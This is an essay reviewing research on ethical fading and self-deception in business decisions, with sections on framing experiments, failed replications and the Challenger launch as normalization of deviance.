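# Ethical Fading and Self-Deception in Risky AI Development Decisions

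## What ethical fading is and how self-deception is said to produce it

Ethical fading is the process by which people lose sight of the moral aspects of a decision. Suppose a product team knows that a new feature sometimes gives customers harmful advice, but its release meeting covers only the launch date, the cost of a delay and the quarter's revenue. Nobody raises the harm as a reason for or against the release, so the team never weighs it against the money. The team ships the feature, and its members believe that they are decent people who made a business decision.

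Ann Tenbrunsel, who teaches business ethics at the University of Notre Dame, and the psychologist David Messick named the process. In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) traced it to self-deception, an "internal con game" in which people act from self-interest while falsely believing that they have kept to their moral principles. The main rival explanation is a knowing trade-off, in which people recognize what is morally bad about a choice and accept it for the sake of something else. The two can look identical from the outside, since the same feature ships on the same date and the meeting minutes may well be the same.

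### The argument of the 2004 paper

Tenbrunsel and Messick wrote after the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Adelphia, and argued that more ethics training for executives could not have averted them. Ordinary training assumes that executives are more likely to choose well if someone points out the moral side of a decision. Tenbrunsel and Messick thought that executives often do not see the moral side when they make the decision. They attributed this less to poor moral education than to common psychological processes that remove the ethics from a problem before anyone weighs it.

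Ethical fading contradicts the familiar picture of an executive who weighs ethics against profit and chooses profit. Messick and Max Bazerman had already questioned that picture in 1996. In *Ethical Leadership and the Psychology of Decision Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they proposed that unethical decisions "may" stem from psychological tendencies rather than from a trade-off or callousness. Tenbrunsel and Messick made a firmer claim in 2004. They accept that ethical decisions often set self-interest against principle, but deny that people face the conflict openly. People who avoid or disguise the moral implications can take the benefit and still think of themselves as ethical.

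Tenbrunsel and Messick proposed that a cue in the surroundings, such as a system for monitoring compliance, prompts self-deception, which makes the moral features of the situation less prominent. The person then adopts a decision frame, which is a view of the decision as a business, legal, personal or ethical one. People using a business frame apply business criteria and do not consider principles they sincerely hold. Tenbrunsel and Messick had experiments, including one of their own, to support the link between frames and behaviour. They argued that self-deception helps produce the frame, but they did not measure its role directly.

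### Four enablers of self-deception

Much of the paper deals with four "enablers", conditions that make self-deception easier. The most familiar is euphemism. Illegal accounting is called "aggressive", a strategy has "externalities" rather than victims, an army causes "collateral damage", and a firm that lays people off is "right sizing", a phrase that draws attention to the savings and away from the people without jobs. Tenbrunsel and Messick accept that people need abstract language to simplify a complicated world. They worry about labels that hide the moral implications of a choice, and even more about labels that come to serve as its justification. One of their examples fits the theory poorly. As evidence grew that tobacco was addictive, the industry fought to redefine addiction. But people who campaign publicly to change a word's meaning are trying to persuade others, and presumably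 know why they need the change.

The slippery slope combines numbing with bad reasoning. People grow numb as they meet the same ethical problem repeatedly, reproaching themselves a little less each time until the practice is routine. The reasoning, which Tenbrunsel and Messick call "induction", is that a practice close to an accepted one must also be acceptable. If last quarter's accounting was fine and this quarter's differs only slightly, then this quarter's is fine too. Because no single step looks like a change in kind, a company can move from a lawful practice to an unlawful one over many steps without anyone noticing.

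In *Ethical Breakdowns*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel (2011) describe an experiment on gradual change that Bazerman ran with Francesca Gino. Participants playing auditors approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. They could earn a percentage of the jar's contents for each approval, but faced a $5 fine if caught approving an exaggerated estimate. Over 16 rounds the estimates rose to the same suspicious level, in small steps for some auditors and abruptly for others. The auditors who saw small steps were twice as likely to approve the final estimates. But they were judging someone else's honesty, a limitation of this line of research that Chugh and Kern (2016) also note in *A dynamic and cyclical model of bounded ethicality*. The research therefore bears more directly on supervisors than on people whose own conduct is slipping. In *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*,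 Codreanu (2026) applies the idea of gradual fading to whole organizations, which brings it close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

The third enabler is error about causes, which lets people place responsibility for a harm elsewhere. People tend to look for a guilty person and overlook the system that made the harm likely, so the system stays as it is. They also assign blame in their own favour. McGill and Tenbrunsel found in 2000 that people's ratings of one cause depended partly on how easily they could imagine a contributing cause having been different, and anyone with a motive to avoid blame can imagine that the other factors might have been different. Finally, people judge omissions more leniently than acts. A seller who keeps quiet about a fault can reason that the buyer should have asked.

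The remaining enabler is that people can see things only from their own point of view. A manager who tries to see a product as a customer does is still imagining the customer's experience from the manager's position. Tenbrunsel and Messick conclude that nobody can accurately judge how their own behaviour affects others, though many ethical theories require this, and that believing one's view is objective is itself self-deception. The other enablers, such as a euphemism or a convenient theory of blame, serve the person who adopts them. Being confined to a single point of view is everyone's condition and needs no motive, so it looks more like ignorance than self-deception.

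### Predicting, acting and remembering

The enablers help explain how one decision loses its moral content, but not why people fail to learn from the experience. "The Ethical Mirage" (2010), by Tenbrunsel, Bazerman, Kristina Diekmann and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, addresses that question. Their model, which they had outlined in *Why We Aren't as Ethical as We Think We Are* (2007), divides a decision into three phases and the person into a "should" self and a "want" self.

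Before the event, the "should" self dominates, and people consult their principles and predict that they will follow them. At the moment of action, the "want" self takes over, and practical concerns crowd out the principles. Afterwards, the "should" self returns, and people remember having behaved better than they did. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, place fading mainly in the middle phase, and add that the inaccurate prediction and the flattering memory make it worse by hiding the lapse before and after it happens. A negotiator who remembers having been fair has no reason to prepare differently for the next negotiation.

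University of Notre Dame's *We're not as ethical as we think we are* illustrates the gap between predicted and actual behavior with a 2001 study by Woodzicka and LaFrance. They asked participants to imagine a job interview in which a man of about 32 asks a young woman whether she has a boyfriend and whether people find her desirable. 68% predicted that they would refuse to answer, and 28% predicted something more drastic, such as walking out. In the actual situation, nobody refused. Just over half ignored the harassment and answered, and 26% politely asked why he wanted to know. The study is good evidence that people predict their own conduct badly, but weak evidence of ethical fading. The interviewees were the targets of the misconduct, not the people committing it, and an applicant may recognize harassment and answer anyway because she wants the job.

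### Bounded ethicality and moral disengagement

Bounded ethicality is a wider concept than ethical fading. Dolly Chugh, Mahzarin Banaji and Bazerman introduced the term in 2005, modeling it on Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", to describe the systematic ways in which people depart from their own values without being aware of it. For example, people claim too much credit, discount the future and give way to conflicts of interest. Rees and colleagues treat ethical fading as central to explaining such behavior, but it cannot be the whole explanation. They also cite research in which people dividing a scarce resource took more than others thought they deserved, without realizing it. Someone can make this mistake after thinking hard about fairness and sincerely concluding that they deserve the larger share, in which case the ethical question has not faded from view.

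Moral disengagement is Albert Bandura's term for the justifications by which people switch off their own moral standards. Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, gives an example from her own teaching. An MBA student wrote in an essay that theft was wrong and he would never steal, then confessed to taking a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying. When Moore pointed out the contradiction, he replied that Starbucks was greedy, that the cost to it was "minute and irrelevant", and that his habit was "a new Starbucks purchasing policy". He had noticed the moral question and had a reply ready, whereas in ethical fading the person does not notice the question.

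The distinction between moral disengagement and ethical fading blurs in practice. Euphemism is on both Bandura's list and Tenbrunsel and Messick's. Rees and colleagues also argue that disengagement can cause fading, because when a group splits a task into routine pieces, each member feels less responsible for the result and the ethical side of the whole becomes harder to see. A practice that people once had to make excuses for can become so routine that it no longer seems to need an excuse.

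### Self-deception or inattention?

Tenbrunsel and Messick acknowledge a central difficulty in the theory. Following the philosopher Sissela Bok, they note that people who deceive themselves must, it seems, know that there is something to hide. They leave open whether the process is conscious.

Moore describes Gur and Sackheim's strict 1979 test for self-deception, which requires a person to hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time, be unaware of doing so, and have a motive for it. Gur and Sackheim recorded people's voices, played them thirty clips of their own and other voices, and measured the electrical response of their skin, which is higher when people confront themselves. Participants sometimes failed to identify their own voice, yet their skin responded as if they had recognized it. Their mistakes also varied with whether the experimenters had just raised or lowered their self-esteem,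 which suggests a motive. Most later research, Moore writes, shows people steering their attention, interpretations or memories towards what they would like to be true, but does not show them holding two contradictory beliefs at once. Ehrich and Irwin, for example, found in 2005 that shoppers who care about the ethical record of a product they want ask about it too seldom. Their concern gives them a reason to avoid the answer.

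Even this looser sense of self-deception involves some knowledge and some motive, but later accounts of fading often leave out both. Rees and colleagues define fading as a cognitive process in which other salient issues mask the ethical elements of a situation. In Ethical Systems' *Featured Collaborator for December*, Tenbrunsel describes people who "do not realize" that they face an ethical decision. An honest engineer absorbed in a deadline would fit both descriptions, even with nothing to hide from anyone.

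Rees and colleagues open with a case that contains both versions. They show readers the returns of four investment funds and ask which one an adviser should recommend. Most people choose the fund with high, steady returns and overlook that such returns are impossible over a long period. Its figures come from a fund that invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. People who pick it from a chart miss the problem and have nothing to gain by missing it. Rees and colleagues then quote a trader who had watched Madoff's returns for years. He and his colleagues knew that the gains were statistically impossible but avoided thinking about it: "You'd stop yourself from wondering."

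An experiment by Fan, Yang and Guo, in *The Influence of Moral Standards on Self-Deception in Deceptive Behavior*, favours the motivated version over inattention, at least for lying. Their results suggest that people who choose to do wrong have a stronger motive to deceive themselves than people acting on instructions, who feel less guilt and have less need to protect their self-image. Inattention would not explain this difference, because it should not depend on who made the choice.

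The Ford Pinto shows how hard the question is to answer for a real product. According to Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, Ford's engineers learned from crash tests before production that the fuel tank could rupture, but the company's leaders went ahead because the assembly line was ready. An analysis that assigned dollar amounts to a redesign, lawsuits and lives favoured paying the lawsuits. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few if any of the executives believed they were making an unethical choice, because they saw it as purely a business decision. Yet people who assign a dollar value to deaths are aware of those deaths. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel also quote a Ford official who called safety "taboo" with Lee Iacocca, the executive closely involved in the launch, and said that anyone who raised the tank problem with him would have lost their job. Employees must know what a taboo covers in order to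 observe it. In their 1996 article, Messick and Bazerman wrote that Ford's executives knew of the fire risk and that an effort to conceal the decision had failed. Concealment suggests that someone expected the public to object. The evidence fits self-deception or a knowing trade-off better than simple inattention, and different people at Ford may have been in different positions.

Whether ethical fading comes from self-deception or inattention affects who is to blame and how much. People who deceive themselves had some grasp of the truth and a reason to avoid it, so they remain responsible for looking away, though perhaps less so than people who knowingly accepted the harm. People who were inattentive are negligent if they ought to have noticed. Part of the responsibility then lies with whoever decided what they would attend to. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue this about leaders who set sales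 or production goals without thinking through how employees will meet them.

Asking the people involved will rarely settle whether they saw the ethical problem at the time. Moore thinks that Ken Lay, the former chief executive of Enron, probably felt sincere when he told CNN in 2004 that his integrity mattered most to him. If the three-phase model is right, he would have felt that way whether or not he had seen the problem at the time, because people remember their own conduct as better than it was. Executives also have a strong incentive to say they didn't see a problem, even if they did.

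### What follows for ethics training

Tenbrunsel and Messick claim that ethics training has only limited effect if it ignores self-deception. They cite research that the effects of training are short-lived, cases in which codes of conduct made no discernible difference, and a 2003 survey in which more than half of MBA graduates did not find their ethics training very useful at work. In their explanation, a course may well encourage an ethical frame, but self-deception competes with that frame in the office and can replace it with a business one. Zasky (2011), in *Ethical Blind Spots*, quotes a stronger claim by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, that ethics interventions "have failed and will continue to fail" because they assume that people recognize an ethical dilemma when they meet one. This claim goes beyond the 2004 evidence and fits poorly with the finding by Fan and colleagues that a heightened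 awareness of moral standards could inhibit self-deception.

Under the changes proposed in 2004, individuals would learn the four enablers and distrust their own motives and justifications. Organizations would look for structural features that promote unethical behaviour and find out which decision frames their employees actually use. The advice to individuals has an obvious weakness, since they would have to notice a process that works by escaping their notice. Later proposals rely less on self-inspection. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel want companies to remove conflicts of interest altogether, because a decade of research had found that awareness of a conflict does not necessarily reduce its influence. To counter the slippery slope, they suggest that a manager who senses something amiss ask a colleague to look at all the relevant data at once, so that several years of gradual change show up as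 a single jump.

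## Experiments on business framing and dishonesty

If ethical fading occurs, people who see a choice as a business decision should behave worse than people who see it as an ethical one. Psychologists have tested this prediction mostly with short games and written scenarios. They have found some link between how a decision is framed and dishonesty, but the evidence is weaker than popular accounts of ethical fading suggest.

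### Weak penalties and cooperation

In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) report three studies of dilemmas in which people could cooperate or act in their own interest. In the first two, people cooperated less when there was a weak penalty for failing to cooperate than when there was none. The second study suggested that this was because the penalty led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one.

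When deciding whether to cut pollution, a factory manager who faces no penalty may ask whether polluting is right. A small fine may lead the manager to ask instead whether polluting is worth the fine, and it often is.

Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, describe a scenario from the 1999 research in which an industry faced possible legislation to limit its toxic gases. Participants could call the decision business, ethical, legal, environmental, personal or something else, and 96% chose business or ethical. Those who called it ethical cooperated more, though some people in each group did not fit this pattern.

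Writers on business ethics often report that about 94% of people in an ethical frame behaved ethically, against about 44% in a business frame. These figures are unconfirmed, and Rees and colleagues, including Tenbrunsel, who ran the original research, describe its result without them. The difference is also a correlation, because the researchers varied the penalty but participants reported their own frames. People who already wanted to pollute may have called the choice a business decision as an excuse, in which case the frame did not cause their behaviour.

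Penalties do not always lead people to overlook ethics. In an accounting dissertation, Sooy found that penalties that attached fault to the manager or targeted the firm could increase managers' awareness of the ethical issue and their compliance. One possible explanation is that a penalty carrying blame marks the act as wrong, while a small fine can look like a fee for doing it.

### Assigning people a frame

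To separate cause from effect, Rees and colleagues assigned frames at random. For their first study, they recruited 219 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 60 cents each. One group watched a one-minute commercial for a large tablet screen that would make an office more productive. Another watched a commercial from the same company that showed a woman using technology to help children communicate and encouraged viewers to think about how they could help others. A comparison group watched a video of people using smartphones socially, and a control group watched no video.

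Participants then divided an imaginary $87 with an imaginary recipient, who had to accept any offer and knew only that the pot held between $5 and $90. They also told the recipient how much the pot held. The researchers measured dishonesty by how far participants understated the amount.

The business group understated the pot by $15.25 on average and the ethical group by $5.76. The group that saw no video understated it by $16.09 and the smartphone group by $19.25, and neither figure differed reliably from the business group's. The business and ethical groups therefore differed because the ethical commercial reduced lying, not because the business commercial increased it.

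The data from Rees and colleagues only partly support their suggestion that a business frame has become most people's default, so that a business commercial changes little. Of the people who watched the business commercial, 95% reported a business mindset. Those who watched the smartphone commercial did not favour any one mindset, yet they lied at least as much. A simpler explanation is that many people will lie in a game like this unless something has just reminded them of other people's interests.

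The lie is also puzzling if the moral issue had faded from participants' minds. The recipient could not refuse, so understating the pot earned the participant nothing and could only make a small offer look fairer. People who try to look fair have presumably noticed that the split raises a question of fairness.

The second study produced a weaker result. At a university in the southern United States, 202 students spent a minute describing a picture of a stack of money, the tablets of the Ten Commandments or a fish, and then played the same game. Rees and colleagues analysed answers from 179 students. Those who saw the money understated the pot by about $9 more than those who saw the tablets, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The money group again did not differ reliably from the neutral group, which this time saw the fish.

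Rees and colleagues mainly wanted to know how people reason in each frame, so they questioned the students after the game. Students who had seen the money reported thinking more about their own success and interests, which the researchers treated as a sign of cost–benefit analysis. They also reported less concern for the recipient and less abstract thought about why they were making the allocation. Cost–benefit thinking and concern for the recipient statistically accounted for part of the link between frame and lying. However, students who had just understated the pot may have described their reasoning to fit what they had done. The researchers also disclose in a footnote that earlier studies, left out of the published paper, found no difference between the frames in concern for oneself, which fits poorly with the emphasis on self-interest.

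### Changing how people reason

Rees and colleagues tried to change the reasoning directly in three further online studies, with 137, 151 and 210 participants. Participants wrote about what a business or an ethical decision involves, then completed words such as "profit" or "virtue". Some also weighed the costs and benefits to themselves, thought about the recipient, or described a Monday two years away, a standard way of encouraging abstract thought. The table shows how much, on average, each group then understated the $87 pot.

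| Study | Task before the game | Business frame | Ethical frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | No extra task | $21.89 | $5.45 |
| 3a | Weigh costs and benefits to oneself | $16.29 | $22.88 |
| 3b | Consider effects on oneself | $26.15 | $6.42 |
| 3b | Consider effects on oneself and the recipient | $12.85 | $10.46 |
| 3c | Describe next Monday | $18.75 | $12.05 |
| 3c | Describe a Monday two years away | $7.77 | $14.69 |

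In the ethical frame, people who weighed their own costs and benefits understated the pot by about four times as much as those who did not. The same task made no reliable difference in the business frame. Rees and colleagues connect this finding to the Ford Pinto, but Ford's analysis put a price on other people's deaths, whereas these participants considered only what they stood to gain or lose. Rees and colleagues did not test whether a cost–benefit analysis that includes harm to customers, as a company's can, makes people less honest.

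Thinking about the recipient roughly halved lying in the business frame. This is probably the most useful result for a company, because a manager can ask a team to write down how a decision will affect customers without first persuading anyone that the decision is an ethical one. Describing a distant Monday also reduced lying in the business frame, though the task mentions neither ethics nor the recipient. Rees and colleagues think abstract thought brings people's values to mind, but they call their evidence inconclusive because abstract thinking was only weakly related to honesty in the second study.

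All three studies are small, with about 35 to 50 people in each group, and the p-values for their key results ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually accept results below 0.05. Because the groups are small and the p-values are close to that cut-off, the results need replication before a company relies on them.

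### Losses and time pressure

Kern and Chugh (2009), in *Bounded Ethicality*, used "frame" differently, to mean whether a description mentions a possible gain or a possible loss. They told some participants they had a 25% chance of gaining something and others they had a 75% chance of losing it. The odds are the same, but people generally do more to avoid a loss than to get an equal gain.

In one experiment, 55 undergraduates imagined being entrepreneurs who wanted to buy a competitor's business. They could hire a consultant to get inside information from the competitor's contacts. Students who read about a possible loss rated their likelihood of hiring the consultant at 4.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.77 for those who read about a possible gain.

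Kern and Chugh then had 92 part-time MBA students, most of whom worked full-time, negotiate in pairs over the sale of a family property. The sellers wanted a buyer who would use the property tastefully. The buyers represented a developer of high-rise hotels and were instructed not to reveal its plan. About 65% of the buyers facing a "loss" lied about or misrepresented the intended use, compared with 33% of those facing a "gain".

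As a group, the buyers facing a loss also rated themselves as less honest afterwards than the other buyers did, which counts against ethical fading as an explanation. However, they may have recognized the dishonesty only when they answered a questionnaire about it, or regarded bluffing as part of a classroom exercise.

The last experiment tested time pressure. Kern and Chugh asked 93 people to imagine selling a stereo before a trip and to say how likely they were to invent a rival offer. Among those told to answer quickly, the average was 5.46 out of seven with loss wording and 3.88 with gain wording. The wording made no reliable difference among those told to take their time. Kern and Chugh concluded that the effect of loss wording comes from automatic thinking, which deliberation can correct.

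This is only modest support for giving people time to think. The people who took their time spent an average of 13.3 seconds on the question, compared with 10.2 seconds for those in a hurry. In a separate study of 162 people using the consultant scenario, instructions about timing changed how long people took but not how ethically they chose. Later experiments have often, though not always, found more cheating when people face a loss.

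### Gradual change and the challenged data

The auditing experiments with jars of money, which seemed to show that people overlook gradual misconduct, have lost most of their credibility. Gino and Bazerman reported four of them in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). The jar always held about $10, and the final estimates were about $14. In the first study, 76 participants approved 52% of those final estimates after a gradual rise, compared with 24% after a sudden jump.

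Even if the results are taken at face value, some participants probably approved an estimate they thought was too high, rather than simply failing to notice the rise. In the second study, 74 participants stopped approving estimates after the twelfth round and made their own, and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. Their perception seemed to have shifted a little, but not nearly enough to explain why 59% of them had just approved an estimate of $14.

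Of these experiments, the third study, with 148 participants, tried most directly to measure whether people were thinking about ethics. Participants completed 12 word fragments, such as one beginning with "ch" that could become "cheat" or "chime". Those who had seen the gradual rise produced an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behaviour, against 1.34 in the other group, and had spent less time on each approval. Gino and Bazerman inferred that slow change kept people from thinking about ethics. In a fourth study, 65 participants earned $1 for each correct judgement. Approvals fell to 19% after a gradual rise and 3% after a jump, so the effect seemed to persist even when people had a reason to catch exaggeration.

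In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement appears on the Many Co-Authors page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, which records who handled the paper's data. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, and that it had not confirmed the original result. He also said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he had never had the raw data and could not reproduce the published results.

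Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that six of Gino's co-authors, including Bazerman, created the site after Harvard asked in June 2023 for four of her papers to be retracted over concerns about data tampering. Harvard concluded in an internal report that she had committed research misconduct in those papers, according to the Atlantic article *The Fraudulent Science of Success*. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, so the main reason to set it aside is the failed replication.

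Studies of people's own conduct also conflict on whether gradual change makes serious misconduct more likely. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor corruption. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that small transgressions led to larger ones, but attributes this to moral disengagement rather than ethical fading.

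### Other failed replications

Moral reminders have also done badly in replications. The picture of the Ten Commandments in the second study by Rees and colleagues drew on a 2008 experiment in which people who had listed the commandments cheated less on a later task. Bruno Verschuere and Ewout Meijer led an attempt to repeat the 2008 experiment. Their main analysis, of 4,674 participants in 19 laboratories, did not reproduce the effect, according to Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018). A commercial about helping children is a different kind of prompt and might still work, but the failed replication is a reason to doubt that a brief ethical cue reliably makes people honest.

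A 2014 experiment by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal came closer to testing business framing among people at work. They reported that bankers became more dishonest after thinking about their jobs. In 2019 Rahwan and colleagues found no significant increase among the bankers they tested, and FORRT's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication. The effect may vary between banks or countries, but these results don't justify assuming that thinking about business makes professionals in general dishonest. Another entry in the atlas, FORRT's *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*, lists a failed 2026 replication of a study of moral frames and bribery.

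The problem extends across the field. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 test statistics from 99 articles. He estimated that few of the results would replicate, that many studies were missing from the published record, and that the risk of false discoveries was inflated. A new finding from a few dozen people per group therefore deserves less confidence than its p-value alone would justify.

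### What participants had in mind

Most of these experiments recorded only what people chose. Researchers also need to know what each person was thinking when they chose in order to distinguish ethical fading from a knowing trade-off.

Among the experiments on business framing, the second study by Rees and colleagues came closest to measuring how participants saw the decision. The students rated how far the allocation had been a business decision and how far an ethical one, and their ratings differed depending on which picture they had seen. But they gave the ratings after playing, when those who had lied had a reason to play down the ethics. In the three later studies, the researchers checked the frame by asking participants which kind of decision they had described earlier. Participants could answer correctly by remembering the instructions, even if they did not see the game as a business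 matter.

Some participants in those later studies did write down their thoughts just before making an offer. These notes could show whether participants thought about honesty unprompted, but Rees and colleagues do not report an analysis of them. Asking participants directly whether they see an ethical issue would be less useful, because the question itself could make them think of one.

These games also had much lower stakes than a company's decisions. The $87, the stereo and the competitor's business were imaginary, and participants in the jar studies could earn at most about $25 beyond their basic fee. Rees and colleagues note that research comparing real with hypothetical payouts is inconclusive. Larger stakes might strengthen self-interest, or they might make a serious harm harder to overlook.

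Most participants were students or online workers. Kern and Chugh's part-time MBA students were closer to the managers the theory describes, but they were negotiating for a class. Except in that negotiation, participants decided alone and within minutes. A company may spend months deciding whether to launch a product, which gives its employees many chances to raise a possible harm or avoid the subject.

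## The Challenger launch as ethical fading and as normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel treat the decision as a case of ethical fading. Diane Vaughan built her theory of the normalization of deviance on the same events.

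### The night before the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would be about 26°F at launch. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past some of them and left black soot. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F.

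The NASA managers on the line came from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not support the new limit and that the limit might delay the launch until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers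 made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. The commission found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

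### A "management decision"

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel present their interpretation in the essay *Launching Into Unethical Behavior* (2011). The blog post *Ethics, Risk, and Management* (2011) reproduces much of it, including their verdict that Mason's call for a management decision was "predictably devastating". They argue that the phrase helped the ethics of the decision, which they equate with saving lives, fade from consideration, and they ask readers to imagine that Mason had called for an ethical decision instead. They cite the research on business framing, including the unconfirmed figures of 94% and 44%. In the University of Notre Dame's *Increasing Your Odds*, Tenbrunsel also argues that separating an engineer's recommendation from a manager's is a form of compartmentalizing that leads to ethical fading.

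Lund's testimony is the best evidence for this reading. The commission's chairman asked him why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund replied that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that it was not, and it could not prove the motor would fail. He did not realize until several days later that the roles had switched: "I should have detected that, but I did not". His answer had changed because the question had changed, and he had not noticed, much as the theory of decision frames predicts.

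But Lund failed to notice that the burden of proof had changed, which is different from forgetting about the crew. He also attributed the change to the NASA managers' reaction, which came before Mason's remark about hats. And because Lund had helped approve a fatal launch, he had good reason to remember his lapse as unconscious.

People that night contrasted management with engineering, not with ethics. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had asked that afternoon for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision", presumably because he expected the two to differ. An engineering frame is no more explicitly moral than a management one, yet it favoured the crew because Thiokol's engineers were used to demanding proof of safety. The framing experiments did not test a frame of this kind.

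The managers also discussed safety. Mason and Lund remembered calmly reviewing the engineering facts, which they thought were inconclusive, so someone had to make a judgement. The managers agreed that the first O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal the joint if the first did not. Those are reasons to think a launch safe, even if the wish to please NASA made them seem stronger than they were. A defender of the fading account could reply that "erosion" is an abstract word for a danger to seven people, and so partly serves as a euphemism.

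The engineers had, however, described the danger in concrete terms. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life", and Lund himself wrote the next month that a leak would be "catastrophic", as the commission records. On the night of the decision, McDonald told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. If the moral issue faded for Lund, it faded even though he had known for months what a leak could do and had heard the engineers object that evening. The theory of ethical fading allows for this, but a knowing trade-off would explain the decision equally well, since Lund and his fellow managers may have weighed a risk they thought small against the displeasure of their main customer. Boisjoly believed that they were under a lot of pressure and had made "a very tough decision", which suggests he thought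 they saw reasons on both sides. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel also fault the engineers for an error in data analysis that has little to do with ethics. When the engineers looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage, they examined only the seven flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern, and left out the 17 without. The commission examined all 24 flights and found damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. According to Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, the full data implied a chance of failure above 99%.

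*Ethics, Risk, and Management* objects that this must mean a failure of the O-rings, which earlier shuttles had survived, and that it is often hard to say what level of risk is ethical. Spaceflight is never safe, so refusing every risk would mean never launching. This is a serious problem for the fading account. If Mason had asked for an ethical decision, the managers would still have had to estimate the danger, and with only those seven flights as evidence, they might have launched with a clear conscience.

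### How damage became acceptable

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) gives Vaughan's full explanation, which starts with events in 1977, and *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarizes it. Vaughan uses "normalization of deviance" to mean that engineers and managers together developed a view of the boosters that let them carry on as if nothing were wrong, even though they kept seeing evidence of a problem.

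The commission's history of the joint illustrates the process. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so any burn departed from the design. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Some engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol did not believe the test proved a serious problem, and the joint stayed much as it was.

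On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring. Thiokol attributed the damage to gas being focused into a jet by small holes in the putty that shielded the ring. It calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches, and found in laboratory tests that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. The margin was only about 5%, but Thiokol now had an explanation for the unexpected damage and an estimate of its maximum depth. After further damage in February 1984, NASA approved the next flight at its highest-level review while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

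Damage then became common, apparently because NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the seals, which blew more holes in the putty. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol reported that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". On a flight that April, one ring eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. NASA concluded that a weak leak check had missed a faulty seal, strengthened the check and kept flying. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this way of deciding to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe return as a reason to lower the standard a little more.

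Vaughan stresses that this looked different at the time. After each incident the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then analysed it, found a local cause, fixed it, and reclassified the risk as acceptable. *System Effects* gives three reasons why the warnings did not alarm them. Some were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one. Others seemed weak, because they arose in unusual circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, had described the weather before the January 1985 flight as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to confirm that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

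NASA's formal reviews failed to interrupt this process. Before every launch, specialists from outside the booster group questioned its analysis aggressively. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the group for the data they needed to challenge it. The group's conclusion therefore gained authority with each review as it moved up the hierarchy. Vaughan argues that obeying the rules made matters worse, because people who had followed every procedure felt sure they had reached the right answer.

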